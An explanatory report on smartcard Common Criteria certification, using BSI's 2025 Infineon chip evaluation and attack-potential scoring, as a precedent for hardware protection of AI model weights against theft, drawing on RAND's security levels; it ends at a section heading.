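# Smartcard and secure-element certification as a precedent for hardware protection of AI model weights

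## What is being protected, and the terms of hardware evaluation

Bank cards, passports and phone SIMs contain a small chip that stores secret keys and computes with them. The chip must keep those keys secret even from someone who owns the card and can take it apart in a laboratory. For decades, independent laboratories have tested whether chips meet this requirement by attacking samples with probes, lasers and measuring equipment, and national certification bodies have issued certificates based on the laboratories' reports. The rules come from an international standard, the Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408).

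AI developers now have a related problem because a trained model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, sit in servers that technicians, cloud companies and perhaps spies can physically reach. Developers would like hardware that keeps the weights secret from all of them. Whether the kind of evaluation that made smartcards trusted can also justify trust in that hardware depends largely on how a set of weights differs from a key.

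### A 32-byte key and a terabyte of weights

A language model produces text by multiplying a numerical form of its input by its weights, layer after layer. Training sets the weights and is the expensive part. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who copies the weights avoids the cost of training. They still need computers to run the model, at a cost that RAND put below half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), and a description of the model's architecture, which an expert might infer from the weights. A bank can block a stolen card and issue another with a new key, but nobody can recall a copied model. RAND counts one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently.

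While the weights are in storage, encryption reduces what the developer must guard to the key, because the encrypted file is useless without it. RAND asks for at least 256-bit encryption at every level of its security scale above the lowest, and a 256-bit key is only 32 bytes long. Smartcard chips are designed to protect secrets of this kind. Running the model, however, requires decrypted weights, because homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted numbers, is still far too slow for models of this size. A commercial service that answers users day and night therefore has a decrypted copy on its server almost all the time.

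A model with one trillion weights at one byte each takes up a terabyte, about 31 billion times the size of the key. RAND noted in 2024 that some frontier models had already reached that size. The size helps the defender in one respect, because limiting the rate of output can make the weights very slow to steal. For researchers who need flexible access to the weights, RAND describes the option of a server whose output is limited to 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, transferring a terabyte would take about 285 years, while transferring a key would take about a third of a second.

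The 285-year figure is too optimistic, for three reasons that RAND gives. A copy that keeps only 4 bits of each weight still performs decently, a quarter of a model made of separate "expert" sub-networks might already be dangerous, and attackers will probably find other ways to reduce how much they need to steal. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that a model's effective size is at least ten times smaller than its real size. With a tenfold reduction, the theft would still take almost thirty years, whereas a key is too small for any usable rate limit to protect.

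Inside the machine, a larger secret is harder to protect. Smartcard evaluation developed around small secrets that stay on one chip. A smartcard chip can keep 32 bytes within a few square millimetres of silicon, under a protective mesh, and never send them anywhere. A terabyte of weights fills the memory of several accelerators (the processors, mostly GPUs, that do the model's calculations) and has to cross the connections between chips to get there.

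### What a certificate covers

ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), the current edition of the first part of the Common Criteria, defines the standard's terms. The chip in a bank card is a useful example for understanding them.

The Joint Interpretation Library's *Guidance for smartcard evaluation* (2024), one of a set of documents that European certification bodies share, lists the parts of a smartcard chip: a main processor, a second one for cryptography, a random number generator, several kinds of memory, and security circuitry. An operating system runs on this hardware, and a payment application runs on the operating system. Before an evaluation starts, its sponsor, who requests it and usually pays for it, must state which of these pieces the certificate will cover. The chosen piece, with its exact version and boundary, is the target of evaluation,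 or TOE. It might be the bare chip, the chip with its operating system, or the finished card. If it is the bare chip, the certificate does not cover the payment application that a bank loads later.

A protection profile is a reusable set of security requirements for a type of product, such as smartcard chips. A security target is a document for one product, in which the developer states what the product protects and against whom. The sponsor may base the security target on an existing protection profile, and a bank comparing chips from two manufacturers will prefer that both did so. According to atsec's *Developer intro to CC* (2024), a set of training slides from an evaluation laboratory, evaluators examine the target of evaluation (TOE) against the requirements in the security target, not against a general idea of a secure product.

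The developer's choice of words therefore matters a lot. A security target lists threats and assumptions about the product's surroundings, and evaluators do not test the assumptions. The developer of a bank card can reasonably assume that the factory that writes the keys onto the card keeps its own copies secret. It would be absurd to assume that no attacker will ever hold the card, since thieves steal cards. But the developer of a server processor could reasonably assume that the server is in a locked and guarded room. That assumption would exclude every attack that needs physical access from the evaluation, and the certificate would still be valid.

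Two numbers describe how thoroughly a product was evaluated. The better known is the evaluation assurance level, or EAL, which runs from 1 to 7. Each level is a package of assurance requirements. EAL1 requires little more than a check that the functions work as described. At EAL4, the evaluators also study the design and at least part of the source code or circuit description. From EAL5 upward, the developer has to describe the design in increasingly formal notation, and EAL7 requires formal verification. The EAL does not directly measure how strong a product's security is, so a product that claims only modest protection can still earn a high EAL after very close scrutiny.

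The second number matters more for physical attacks. The Common Criteria family of requirements for vulnerability analysis, AVA_VAN, runs from 1 to 5, and here the level does track the attacker. At levels 1 and 2 the product must resist attackers of basic attack potential, at level 3 enhanced-basic, at level 4 moderate, and at level 5 high. (Attack potential is a points score for the time, skill, knowledge, samples and equipment that an attack needs.)

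An ordinary EAL4 evaluation includes only AVA_VAN.3. The Joint Interpretation Library uses "EAL4+", a common level for smartcards, as its worked example. There, the plus adds AVA_VAN.5 and a stricter requirement for security at the developer's own sites. On another kind of product, the plus may add only a procedure for fixing reported flaws. Two products can therefore both be rated "EAL4+" even though a laboratory has seriously tried to break only one of them.

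The introduction to the ISO/IEC standard warns that an evaluation is meaningful only for the properties it covered and the methods it used, and that a method poorly suited to the product can produce meaningless results. The standard also omits criteria for most organisational, personnel and physical controls around a product. This omission matters little for a bank card carried by a stranger, but guards and staff vetting provide much of the protection in a data centre, and they need a separate assessment.

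### How attackers get secrets out of a chip

Physical attacks on chips fall into three families. The least invasive is the side-channel attack, which recovers a secret by measuring how long a computation takes, how much power it draws, or the electromagnetic field it gives off.

Suppose a bank card encrypts data with its key while an attacker records its power use, which depends slightly on the bits the chip is handling. The attacker collects perhaps thousands of recordings with known inputs and guesses one byte of the key. For each recording, the attacker calculates what the chip would have been handling if the guess were right, then checks whether power use varies accordingly across the recordings. With enough recordings, the right guess fits better than the others. A byte has 256 possible values, so finding a 32-byte key this way takes at most 32 × 256 = 8,192 guesses, compared with up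 to 2²⁵⁶ for a search through all possible keys.

Fault injection disturbs the chip to cause an error the attacker can exploit. The attacker briefly lowers the supply voltage, disrupts the clock signal, or fires a laser or an electromagnetic pulse at the chip. A well-timed fault may cause the processor to skip the instruction that checks a PIN.

A fault can also let an attacker calculate a key from the card's output, and RSA signatures are the standard example. The public modulus *N* is the product of two secret primes, *p* and *q*. To save time, many cards compute a signature once modulo *p* and once modulo *q*, then combine the results. If a fault corrupts only the calculation modulo *q*, the card outputs a wrong signature *s*. With *m* for the padded message and *e* for the public exponent, *s*ᵉ − *m* is then divisible by *p* but not by *q*. The greatest common divisor of *s*ᵉ − *m* and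 *N* is therefore *p*, which is enough to derive the whole private key from one bad signature. Careful designers make the card check each signature before sending it out.

In invasive probing, the attacker opens the package and touches the circuit. They dissolve the casing with acid, then either place fine needles on internal wires to read data as it passes or use a focused ion beam to cut and reconnect tracks, for instance to disable a sensor that would otherwise erase the key. This takes expensive equipment and usually ruins several samples. The boundary between attack families is slightly blurred, because a laser attack also requires opening the package, though not touching the circuit.

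The three families of attack do not apply equally well to model weights. Recovering a secret one byte at a time works well for a 32-byte key but very badly for a trillion bytes of weights. An attacker would do better to use any of these techniques to steal a key, or to find a place where the weights pass through in bulk. Specialists disagree about how feasible this is. RAND lists side-channel attacks and the penetration of physical hardware security among 38 ways to steal weights, and side-channel attacks were among the items on which the experts it consulted disagreed most.

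### Enclaves, attestation and the root of trust

With a server, as with a bank card, the person who possesses the hardware may be the attacker. A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, is a hardware-isolated area of a processor meant to keep code and data safe from the machine's operator, including its administrators and its operating system. The processor usually blocks access by other software and encrypts what the enclave writes to memory. Vendors sell servers with this feature as "confidential computing".

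A developer about to send weights to such a server first needs to know that there is a genuine enclave at the other end, and which program it is running. Attestation provides a signed statement from the hardware on both points. Details differ between products, but the exchange usually goes like this:

1. The hardware measures the software. Before running the first piece of firmware it computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the input changes. That firmware measures the next piece before starting it, and so on up to the program in the enclave. In many designs a register accumulates the results by the rule *new value = hash(old value, latest fingerprint)*, so a program that loads late cannot erase the record of what loaded before it.
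2. The hardware signs the measurements with a private key that traces back to the manufacturer. The signed statement also includes a random number that the developer's server has just sent, which stops anyone from replaying an old statement, and a fresh public key whose private half exists only inside the enclave.
3. The developer's server verifies the statement. It checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates, checks the random number, and compares the measurements with a list of software that the developer accepts.
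4. If everything matches, the server releases the secret. It encrypts the key for the weights with the enclave's public key and sends it over. The enclave recovers the key, decrypts the weights in its protected memory, and starts answering requests.

Each of these steps relies on something earlier, and the component whose correct behaviour all later checks assume is called the root of trust. Here it consists of the signing key and the circuitry and code that take the first measurement. An attacker who extracted the signing key from a single genuine processor, using one of the physical techniques above, could run a fake enclave on an ordinary computer, sign a statement containing the correct measurements, and receive the key for the weights from the developer's server. The verification in step 3 would succeed until the manufacturer learned of the theft and revoked the certificate.

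Attestation provides evidence about which software a machine has loaded, but not about whether the chip can withstand a probing needle or a laser. A laboratory evaluation is the obvious way to get that evidence. Like a bank card's key, the attestation signing key is small and never needs to leave its chip, and evaluators have long experience in attacking secrets of that kind. The same confidence is much harder to justify for a terabyte of decrypted weights in the accelerators' memory.

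### RAND's five levels

The resistance needed depends on the attacker. RAND defined five classes of attacker, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), and five security levels (SL1 to SL5). Each security level should stop the class of attacker with the same number.

| Security level | Attacker class | People and time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 |
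| SL2 | OC2: professional opportunists | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with fewer means but real access | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from various professions, a year | Up to $10 million |
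| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion |

According to RAND, the top cyber-capable nations can mount an OC4 operation more than a hundred times a year, while OC5 covers only the handful of operations that the most capable states care about most. RAND sets a weaker goal for SL5 than for the lower levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, but SL5 requires only that one could plausibly claim this. The experts behind the scale agreed much more on the two lowest levels than on the two highest. Some thought that SL3 measures would suffice against everyone, and others that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

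The scale nevertheless remains in use. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) reuses the attacker classes unchanged for the protection of research ideas, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for AI data centres, takes its name from the scale's top level.

SL5 and AVA_VAN.5 are levels on unrelated scales. An AVA_VAN.5 certificate means that a laboratory, working within its own time and budget, found no practical attack on one product that scored below a certain threshold. SL5 describes a whole organisation, including its buildings, staff and suppliers, facing an adversary that can spend a billion dollars. A certified chip might be a good component in such an organisation, but the certificate alone does not show that the chip would withstand an OC5 attack.

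RAND first recommends confidential computing at SL4 on its scale. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was important, although RAND judged it "still nascent and not production-ready" in mid-2024. The recommendation has three conditions. First, the TEE must include protection against physical attacks, which GPU TEEs lacked at the time. Second, the weights must be encrypted with a key that the TEE itself generated and that exists nowhere else. Third, the TEE may run only audited, signed code that was fixed in advance and that outputs only the model's response.

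The second condition is stricter than the exchange described above, where the developer's server holds the key and distributes it. Read literally, it requires the developer to first send the weights to each enclave over a protected channel, so that the enclave can encrypt them under its own key. This removes the central key server as a target, but every machine needs a separate encrypted copy.

For SL5, RAND proposes storing weights either on a completely isolated network or in a variant of the hardware security module (HSM). RAND expects all production use to need the HSM variant. An ordinary HSM is a tamper-protected box that holds the most valuable keys of banks and certificate authorities and uses them on request. RAND's variant would hold the weights, perform inference and a restricted form of fine-tuning, and have no way of outputting the weights. Hardware rather than signed software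 would enforce these limits. RAND knew of no implementation and left many design questions open, including how such devices would exchange weights during training.

RAND also recommended a tamperproof enclosure around each device, conforming to "Security Level 6" of FIPS 140-3, the American standard for cryptographic modules. FIPS 140-3 has only four levels, so the reference is presumably a mistake. RAND added that meeting the standard might not be enough, and advised developers to seek guidance from national security agencies.

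## How a smartcard chip is evaluated and certified

On 5 August 2025, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) certified a family of Infineon smartcard chips. The 40-page report that BSI (2025) published with the certificate records who evaluated the chip, against which claims, and under what conditions the result holds. The chip is fairly typical, with a 16-bit processor in 65-nanometre technology, encryption hardware, encrypted memory, and contact and contactless connections. Infineon's customers add an operating system and applications to turn it into a bank card or passport.

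### What Infineon asked BSI to certify

Infineon sells the chip under eleven identifiers. The eleven variants have the same hardware and differ only in which functions Infineon has blocked. The laboratory, TÜV Informationstechnik (TÜViT), therefore evaluated one variant, and BSI applied the results to the rest. The certificate does not extend to other versions of the chip, or to chips made in other factories, without further investigation.

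The target of evaluation also includes the firmware and several optional software libraries, all specified by exact version. It excludes Toolbox, a library Infineon offers alongside its RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography libraries. A card developer who uses Toolbox is therefore running code that the chip's certificate does not cover.

Infineon claimed EAL5 with additions for the whole target and EAL6 for a subset of the security functions. The additions included AVA_VAN.5, which requires resistance to attackers of high attack potential. The certificate database entry in sec-certs' *Comparing certificates* lists the chip's previous certificate, dated 30 September 2024, as EAL6 throughout. The hardware had not changed between the two certificates, but Infineon had moved to the 2022 edition of the Common Criteria and divided its claim in two. AVA_VAN.5 is part of EAL6, so both certificates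 required the same resistance to attack. A buyer who compared only the EAL numbers would have wrongly concluded that the chip had become weaker.

### The Security IC Platform Protection Profile

Infineon based its security target on the *Security IC Platform Protection Profile with Augmentation Packages* (2014), which BSI lists as BSI-CC-PP-0084. Eurosmart, the European digital security industry association, developed the profile with four chip makers. A revised edition by Infineon, NXP, STMicroelectronics and Thales, the *Security IC Platform Protection Profile including Functional Packages* (2025), keeps the core of the old one.

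The profile lists three assets: the user data on the chip (including cryptographic keys), the card developer's software, and the security services that the chip provides to that software. The chip cannot distinguish a secret key from a public telephone number, so it must protect everything in its protected memory unless the card's software releases it. The profile requires one security service, a physical random number generator, because a predictable generator would produce predictable keys.

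Seven threats follow from these assets.

| Threat | What the attacker does |
|---|---|
| Inherent leakage | Measures power use, emissions or timing during normal operation and works out a secret |
| Physical probing | Reads data inside the chip, with needles or with contactless tools such as an electron probe |
| Malfunction | Disturbs the chip's voltage, clock, temperature or surroundings until a security function fails |
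| Physical manipulation | Alters the circuit or the memory, for instance with a focused ion beam or a laser cutter |
| Forced leakage | Causes a fault or alters the circuit so that normally harmless signals reveal a secret |
| Abuse of functionality | Uses functions meant only for the factory, such as test commands |
| Deficient random numbers | Predicts the chip's random numbers, perhaps after a malfunction or premature ageing |

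The RSA attack that recovers a private key from one faulty signature is an example of forced leakage. Real attacks often combine methods from several rows of the table, because an attacker who wants to probe a wire may first have to remove layers of the chip and work out its layout.

According to Infineon, NXP, STMicroelectronics and Thales, nobody can normally control the chip or its surroundings once the finished product is in use. The profile therefore covers every kind of physical interaction with the chip, and it does not count the plastic card or package around the chip as protection.

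The profile assumes that the companies that package, finish and personalise the card (load it with its owner's data and keys) keep the chips and test data secure until the card reaches its user. It also assumes that the card's software handles keys properly. The chip cannot protect user data from malicious software that the card developer has installed on it.

The minimum assurance level is EAL4 plus AVA_VAN.5, ALC_DVS.2 and ALC_FLR.2. ALC_DVS.2 requires evidence that security at the development and production sites is sufficient. ALC_FLR.2, new in the revised edition, requires a procedure for handling reported flaws. Infineon's EAL5 claim exceeds the minimum in several ways, including by requiring more design evidence.

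The revision made fairly modest changes after a gap of twelve years. Eurosmart's *Public Consultation on Draft PP-0084* (2025) says the aim was to comply with the 2022 edition of the Common Criteria. One general package for cryptographic services replaced three packages for particular algorithms, and a new optional package covers restricting access to areas of memory. Developers must now list the third-party components in their product, and evaluators must consider them in the vulnerability analysis, though the core of that analysis is unchanged.

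BSI (2026) certified the revised profile on 25 February 2026, after an evaluation by the laboratory SGS Digital Trust Services. The certificate is valid until February 2036. A profile evaluation checks whether the requirements are complete and consistent, and involves no attacks on any chip. A further edition is being prepared to add the essential requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, according to Eurosmart's *BSI-CC-PP-0084-V2-2026and BSI-CC-PP-0125-2026* (2026), which also announced a companion profile for chips with mixed assurance levels.

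Chip makers write the requirements for their own products, which is a conflict of interest. Eurosmart's public consultation on the draft profile lasted only twelve days. The resulting profile is still demanding, and the companies do not control how laboratories apply it. Certification bodies help write the separate documents on attack methods and ratings, which take precedence over the profile wherever they conflict with it.

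### From design files to a verdict

Infineon was both the developer and the sponsor of its evaluation. The sponsor chooses a laboratory, usually by inviting tenders, and negotiates the price and schedule. The certification body must approve the scope defined in the security target before the work starts. It then reviews the laboratory's reports and attends meetings until the evaluation ends.

Along with sample chips, the developer gives evaluators a description of every security-relevant interface, the internal design, an explanation of why attackers cannot bypass or tamper with the security functions, and the implementation itself. For a chip, the implementation includes circuit descriptions as well as firmware source code. At minimum, the profile requires the developer to show how a sample of the implementation corresponds to the design. Infineon's claim included a stricter component, ADV_IMP.2,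 which requires the developer to show this for the whole implementation.

These documents determine which attacks the laboratory tries. The Joint Interpretation Library describes a list that starts with every known potential vulnerability for smartcards and changes as evaluators study the product. Evaluators may remove an attack if the source code contains an adequate countermeasure. If in doubt, they keep it on the list, and they need the certification body's agreement to omit any well-known attack.

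Evaluators also add attacks based on what they find in the source code. Suppose a program makes only one check before it releases secret data, and the laboratory knows how to reverse the outcome of a check on this chip with a laser pulse. The evaluators then have the start of an attack, although they must still find the right moment to fire the laser. An outsider without the source code might need months to discover that the check exists. According to the Joint Interpretation Library, AVA_VAN.5 differs from "black box" testing in this use of inside knowledge, rather than in the extra time or effort.

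An attacker who steals the design files gains some of the same advantage, so evaluators also inspect the sites where the chip is designed and made. The profile requires the manufacturer to track the number of wafers and chips through production, destroy scrap, limit access to samples and bind outside partners by non-disclosure agreements. For the Infineon chip, BSI cites audit reports on Infineon sites in Dresden and Klagenfurt and on a factory of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which also makes Nvidia's AI processors. The assessment also covered three distribution centres, in Singapore, Shanghai and the German town of Großostheim.

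Audits in Dresden and Klagenfurt found minor non-conformities that were still open when BSI issued the certificate. BSI gave Infineon until February 2026 to close them. The public report does not describe them, so outsiders cannot judge whether they concerned paperwork or physical security.

Functional testing checks whether the chip behaves as specified. Infineon ran simulations, production tests and dedicated security tests. TÜViT repeated developer tests and added its own. It tested on simulated and real hardware, in the normal user mode and the factory's test mode. The results matched Infineon's.

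In penetration testing, the laboratory scores each successful attack by its difficulty. The product fails if an attack's score is within the range that the developer claims the product can resist. If the attack is harder than that, the product can still pass, and the laboratory records the attack as a "residual vulnerability". With the certification body's consent, evaluators may also skip an attack that they expect to score above the range and record the weakness in the same way. A certified chip may therefore have weaknesses that its evaluators know about but consider too difficult to exploit. The laboratory records these in the detailed evaluation report, which is confidential.

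TÜViT found no successful attack of high attack potential on the Infineon chip. This verdict holds only if the card's software follows the security advice in 18 documents that Infineon supplies with the chip. Some protections exist only partly in hardware and need the right configuration, or additional code, from the card developer. The verdict also excludes the mathematical strength of the algorithms. BSI did not rate that strength, but it marked the functions that offer less than 120 bits of security, including every use of the old Triple-DES cipher and RSA with keys of 2,800 bits or fewer. TÜViT found no weakness in how the chip implements these functions, but a card issuer could still choose an outdated algorithm on a certified chip.

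The evaluation ended on 17 July 2025. BSI then compared the result with those of similar procedures to keep its ratings uniform, and issued the certificate 19 days later.

### Reusing the chip's certificate in a finished card

A bank wants to know whether the whole card is secure, including the software that Infineon did not write. Composite evaluation lets the card's evaluators rely on the chip's certificate instead of attacking the chip again.

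The Joint Interpretation Library recommends evaluating a smartcard in layers, starting with the chip. For a card that runs Java programs, the first evaluation covers the chip, the second covers the operating system on that chip, and the third adds the application. Different developers, laboratories and certification bodies can handle different layers. Evaluating an operating system without its chip would improve confidence that the code is correct, but it would not show whether the product withstands physical attack.

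Slegers (2017), in *CC for Smart Cards and Mobile Security*, a set of conference slides by a certification consultant, summarizes what each layer offers the next. The chip is meant to provide protection from the outside, cryptography that does not leak, and the possibility of writing secure software. A Java Card operating system is meant to add protection of applications from one another. Slegers put an asterisk on nearly all of these promises. The chip offers only the possibility of secure software because its evaluators do not know what software will run on it. They can establish only that a careful developer can make the combination secure.

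The chip maker gives the card developer the security guidance, which lists the measures that the software must implement. The chip's laboratory summarises the results of its vulnerability analysis for the next evaluators in a report called the "ETR for composite evaluation" (ETR means evaluation technical report). In it, the laboratory may also prescribe further tests on the combination of chip and software. TÜViT completed this report for the Infineon chip on 25 July 2025, and it is also confidential.

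The second laboratory then checks whether the software contains the required measures and attacks the combined product. For example, if the chip's guidance requires the software to verify a result twice to guard against corruption by a laser, evaluators look for the second check in the code and try to defeat both. Infineon, NXP, STMicroelectronics and Thales say the chip's evaluation is often inconclusive for the finished product, so evaluators have to repeat tests or design new ones.

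The main drawback of this approach is that each layer depends on the ones below it. The card's evaluation cannot finish before the chip's, and a delay or newly found flaw in a lower layer affects every product built on it. The card's evaluators also have to rely on a summary of the chip's evaluation, because the full report and complete source code normally stay with the laboratory that evaluated the chip. They accept the summary because both laboratories work under the same rules and a certification body has reviewed the chip laboratory's results. Reuse therefore depends on this shared system at least as much as on the summary.

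### Laboratories, shared attacks and recognition

The Common Criteria standard is general enough to cover databases and firewalls, and it gives no instructions for attacking a chip with a laser, so the smartcard industry had to supply its own. *Building Technical Attacks into Common Criteria Evaluations* (Boswell, 2012), a set of slides by the technical manager of an evaluation laboratory, describes how chip makers, laboratories, certification bodies and payment schemes did this together. They adapted the standard's terms to chips, set requirements for laboratories, wrote protection profiles, and agreed on which attacks to try and how to interpret the results.

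A group called JHAS, in which competitors share information about attacks on their products, handles the last task. It maintains a public document on scoring and a confidential catalogue of attack methods. TÜViT used version 2.5 of the catalogue, from May 2022, among other documents, for the Infineon chip. A three-year-old list would be a weak defence by itself, so licensed smartcard laboratories must also show that they know the current state of the art, some of it unpublished, and can research new attacks.

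A new attack takes time to reach the list. In Boswell's account, researchers usually demonstrate it under ideal conditions, then refine the practical details and study countermeasures. Laboratories start building test benches once the attack looks workable, and certification bodies begin to require testing for it when the method is mature. Probing, power analysis, light attacks, electromagnetic analysis, lasers aimed at the back of the chip and double lasers changed what evaluators expected of a product.

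Boswell acknowledged that attacks are hard to repeat consistently, and that the number of possible tests keeps growing while the time for an evaluation does not. It also takes time for a published attack to become a routine part of evaluations, and until then a certificate may give little assurance against it.

Shared methods made it easier for countries to accept one another's certificates. Under SOG-IS, a European agreement whose current version dates from 2010, members recognise certificates for most products only up to EAL4. They recognise higher levels in two technical domains, "smartcards and similar devices" and "hardware devices with security boxes". The Infineon certificate belongs to the first, so SOG-IS members recognise all of it. The wider international arrangement, the CCRA, recognises the same certificate only up to EAL2, plus the certificate's requirements for fixing flaws.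 One reason for the caution, according to Boswell, is that EAL4 may not mean quite the same thing for a smartcard as for a much larger product. In 2012, most product types were already moving back down to EAL2, but smartcards were one of the exceptions.

The European Union has since created its own scheme, EUCC, based on the Common Criteria. The European Commission adopted it in 2024, and it has been replacing the national schemes behind SOG-IS since February 2025. A certificate from one member state is valid in all of them. EUCC has two assurance levels, "substantial" and "high", and AVA_VAN.5 falls under "high". Certification bodies could still finish procedures begun under the old rules, and the Infineon certificate is a German one with SOG-IS recognition. For chips, the change is more legal than technical. The 2026 profile refers to supporting documents from both EUCC and the CCRA and,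 BSI notes, to EUCC's list of agreed cryptographic mechanisms.

Boswell calls evaluation "something you choose (or are forced) to do", and in this market it is often required. EU law requires certification for devices that create qualified electronic signatures, and governments specify certified chips for passports. Payment networks run their own security approval process through their joint body, EMVCo. The chip maker usually pays for the chip's evaluation, though a card issuer or another customer may also sponsor it. The chip maker can recover the cost over a large number of identical chips and the many products built on them.

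### Numbers, duration and expiry

Smartcards account for a large part of all Common Criteria certification. Boswell counted more than 500 certificates by late 2012, by far the largest product category. Slegers gives shares for the period from 1999 to 2017:

| Smartcards' share of | 1999–2017 | Last 5 years | Last 1.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All certificates | 52% | 46% | 41% |
| Certificates at EAL4+ or above | 79% | 89% | 86% |
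| Certificates at AVA_VAN.5, where stated | 98% | 92% | 92% |

The slide is terse, so the last two rows could instead mean the share of smartcard certificates that reached each level. The reading in the table seems more natural, because the first row is plainly a share of all certificates. If that reading is right, evaluators had hardly ever applied AVA_VAN.5 to anything but smartcards. The figures are nine years old and leave out some closely related products, such as the chips in digital tachographs, which record truck drivers' hours.

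How long an evaluation takes depends heavily on preparation. The Joint Interpretation Library's guidance describes six months as achievable for an EAL4+ evaluation, with AVA_VAN.5, of a card's software on an already certified chip. This plan assumes an unlimited supply of evaluators who know the product well, documents that arrive on time and need no revision, and no critical problems. It also requires a familiar type of application and developers trained in the Common Criteria. Six months is therefore closer to a minimum than an average, and a new chip must first go through its own evaluation. The guidance gives no prices, which sponsors and laboratories settle between themselves.

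Re-certification can be quicker because laboratories reuse earlier results. The Infineon chip received its 2025 certificate ten months after the previous one, which would have been valid until December 2028. TÜViT reused parts of its earlier work, concentrated on the new edition of the standard, and ran penetration tests again. Reuse is easiest when the laboratory stays the same. SGS could not reuse the earlier results for the 2026 protection profile because the laboratory had changed.

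The Infineon certificate expires on 4 August 2030, five years after its issue. BSI limits the period because attack methods improve. If other evaluations build on the certificate, BSI recommends regular reassessment, for example every year. Infineon must report relevant changes at its sites and any vulnerability that it or anyone else discovers. BSI can revoke the certificate if a flaw proves exploitable. One such flaw became public in 2024, when a researcher published EUCLEAK, a side-channel attack on Infineon's elliptic-curve library.

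A chip can stay in use after its certificate expires or is revoked. A ten-year passport issued in the certificate's last month would remain valid until 2040, a decade after BSI's assurance about its chip had run out. The issuer would have to decide whether to replace the passport.

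## How laboratories score an attack on a smartcard

A smartcard chip passes AVA_VAN.5 only if every attack that succeeds against it has an attack potential of at least 31 points.

The scoring rules come from JHAS, the industry's attack-sharing group, and exist in two nearly identical texts. European certification bodies use the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024). ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, adapted it for the EUCC scheme as *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), which a group of national certification authorities endorsed in March 2025. This version 2 has applied since 16 December 2025, according to the agency's web page for the document, *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024).

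### Two phases, six factors

Evaluators score each attack in two phases and add the results. The first phase, identification, covers the effort of working out the attack, showing that it works on the product, and writing a script of step-by-step instructions. The second, exploitation, covers the effort of another attacker who follows the script to attack a different copy of the product. Finding the exact spot and moment for a laser pulse might take the first attacker weeks, while the second attacker, who reads both from the script, might need an afternoon.

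| Factor | Points for identification / exploitation | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under an hour 0/0; under a day 1/3; under a week 2/4; under a month 3/6; over a month 5/8; over four months 6/10 | 16 |
| Expertise | Layman 0/0; proficient 2/2; expert 5/4; multiple expert 7/6 | 13 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public information 0/0; restricted 2/2; sensitive 4/3; critical 6/5; critical+ 9 in identification, not practical in exploitation | 14 |
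| Access to samples | Under 10 chips 0/0; under 30 1/2; under 100 2/4; over 100 3/6 | 9 |
| Equipment | None 0/0; standard 1/2; specialised 3/4; bespoke 5/6; multiple bespoke 7/8 | 15 |
| Open samples, or samples with known secrets | Public or not needed 0; restricted 2; sensitive 5; critical 9 (identification only) | 9 |

Elapsed time means the time an attacker would need. Evaluators seldom spend more than three months attacking a product, and ENISA expects about three person-months of testing for a new chip. Evaluators therefore have to extrapolate when they place an attack in the category above four months, and they must support the estimate with measurements.

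A proficient attacker can follow an existing procedure and adjust settings as a manual describes. An expert can devise a new attack, adapt a complex one, or operate a machine that takes long training, such as a focused ion beam. "Multiple expert" applies when an attack needs experts in clearly different fields, such as fault injection and cryptography.

The points for knowledge of the product depend on how closely the developer guards the information. Restricted documents go to customers under a non-disclosure agreement. Only a few individuals know critical+ information, and outsiders can usually see it only on the developer's premises. This factor normally earns no points in exploitation, because the script contains what the second attacker needs to know.

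Laboratories classify equipment mainly by its purchase price. Equipment that costs up to €10,000, such as a high-end graphics card, is standard. Equipment between €10,000 and €200,000, such as a laser workstation, is specialised, and anything more expensive is bespoke.

Access to samples measures how many chips an attacker uses up or has to try. If the developer has included the chip's package in the target of evaluation, a package that is hard to remove can add up to 2 points in identification and 4 in exploitation. ENISA sets a number of samples at which an attack stops being practical. For a production run of *n* chips, the limit is the lower of 2,000 and *n* / (1 + (log *n*)²) in identification, and the lower of 500 and *n* / (1 + (log *n*)³) in exploitation. The limits are 1,025 and 248 for a run of 20,000 chips and 100 and 35 for a run of 1,000, so an attack on a rarer product reaches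 the limit with fewer samples.

Developers give evaluators special chips called open samples. Evaluators can run any test program or bypass countermeasures on some of these chips, and they know the secret key on others. An evaluator can search an open sample for weak spots with a laser without triggering the defences that would disable a real card, then attack the real product at the best spot. Criminals would have to steal such a sample or find an accomplice, so using one adds points to the attack's score. Evaluators score the attack both with the sample, including the extra points, and without it, and normally the lower score counts.

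The total falls into one of five bands:

| Score of the attack | The product resists attackers of | Highest level it can pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | No rating | None |
| 16–20 | Basic attack potential | AVA_VAN.2 |
| 21–24 | Enhanced-basic | AVA_VAN.3 |
| 25–30 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.4 |
| 31 and above | High | AVA_VAN.5 |

If any factor is "not practical", the attack counts as high regardless of the other factors. The meaning of "not practical" depends on how the product is used. Taking a week to extract a key is not practical if the bank blocks lost cards within days, but taking a year may be practical if the key gives access to a whole system. Where evaluators need a general figure, ENISA suggests three to five years, about the lifetime of a generation of cards.

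The successful attack with the lowest score determines the result. If evaluators find a probing attack that scores 38 and a power-analysis attack that scores 26, the chip fails AVA_VAN.5 however hard it is to probe, because a sensible attacker would choose power analysis.

### An AES key for 26 points

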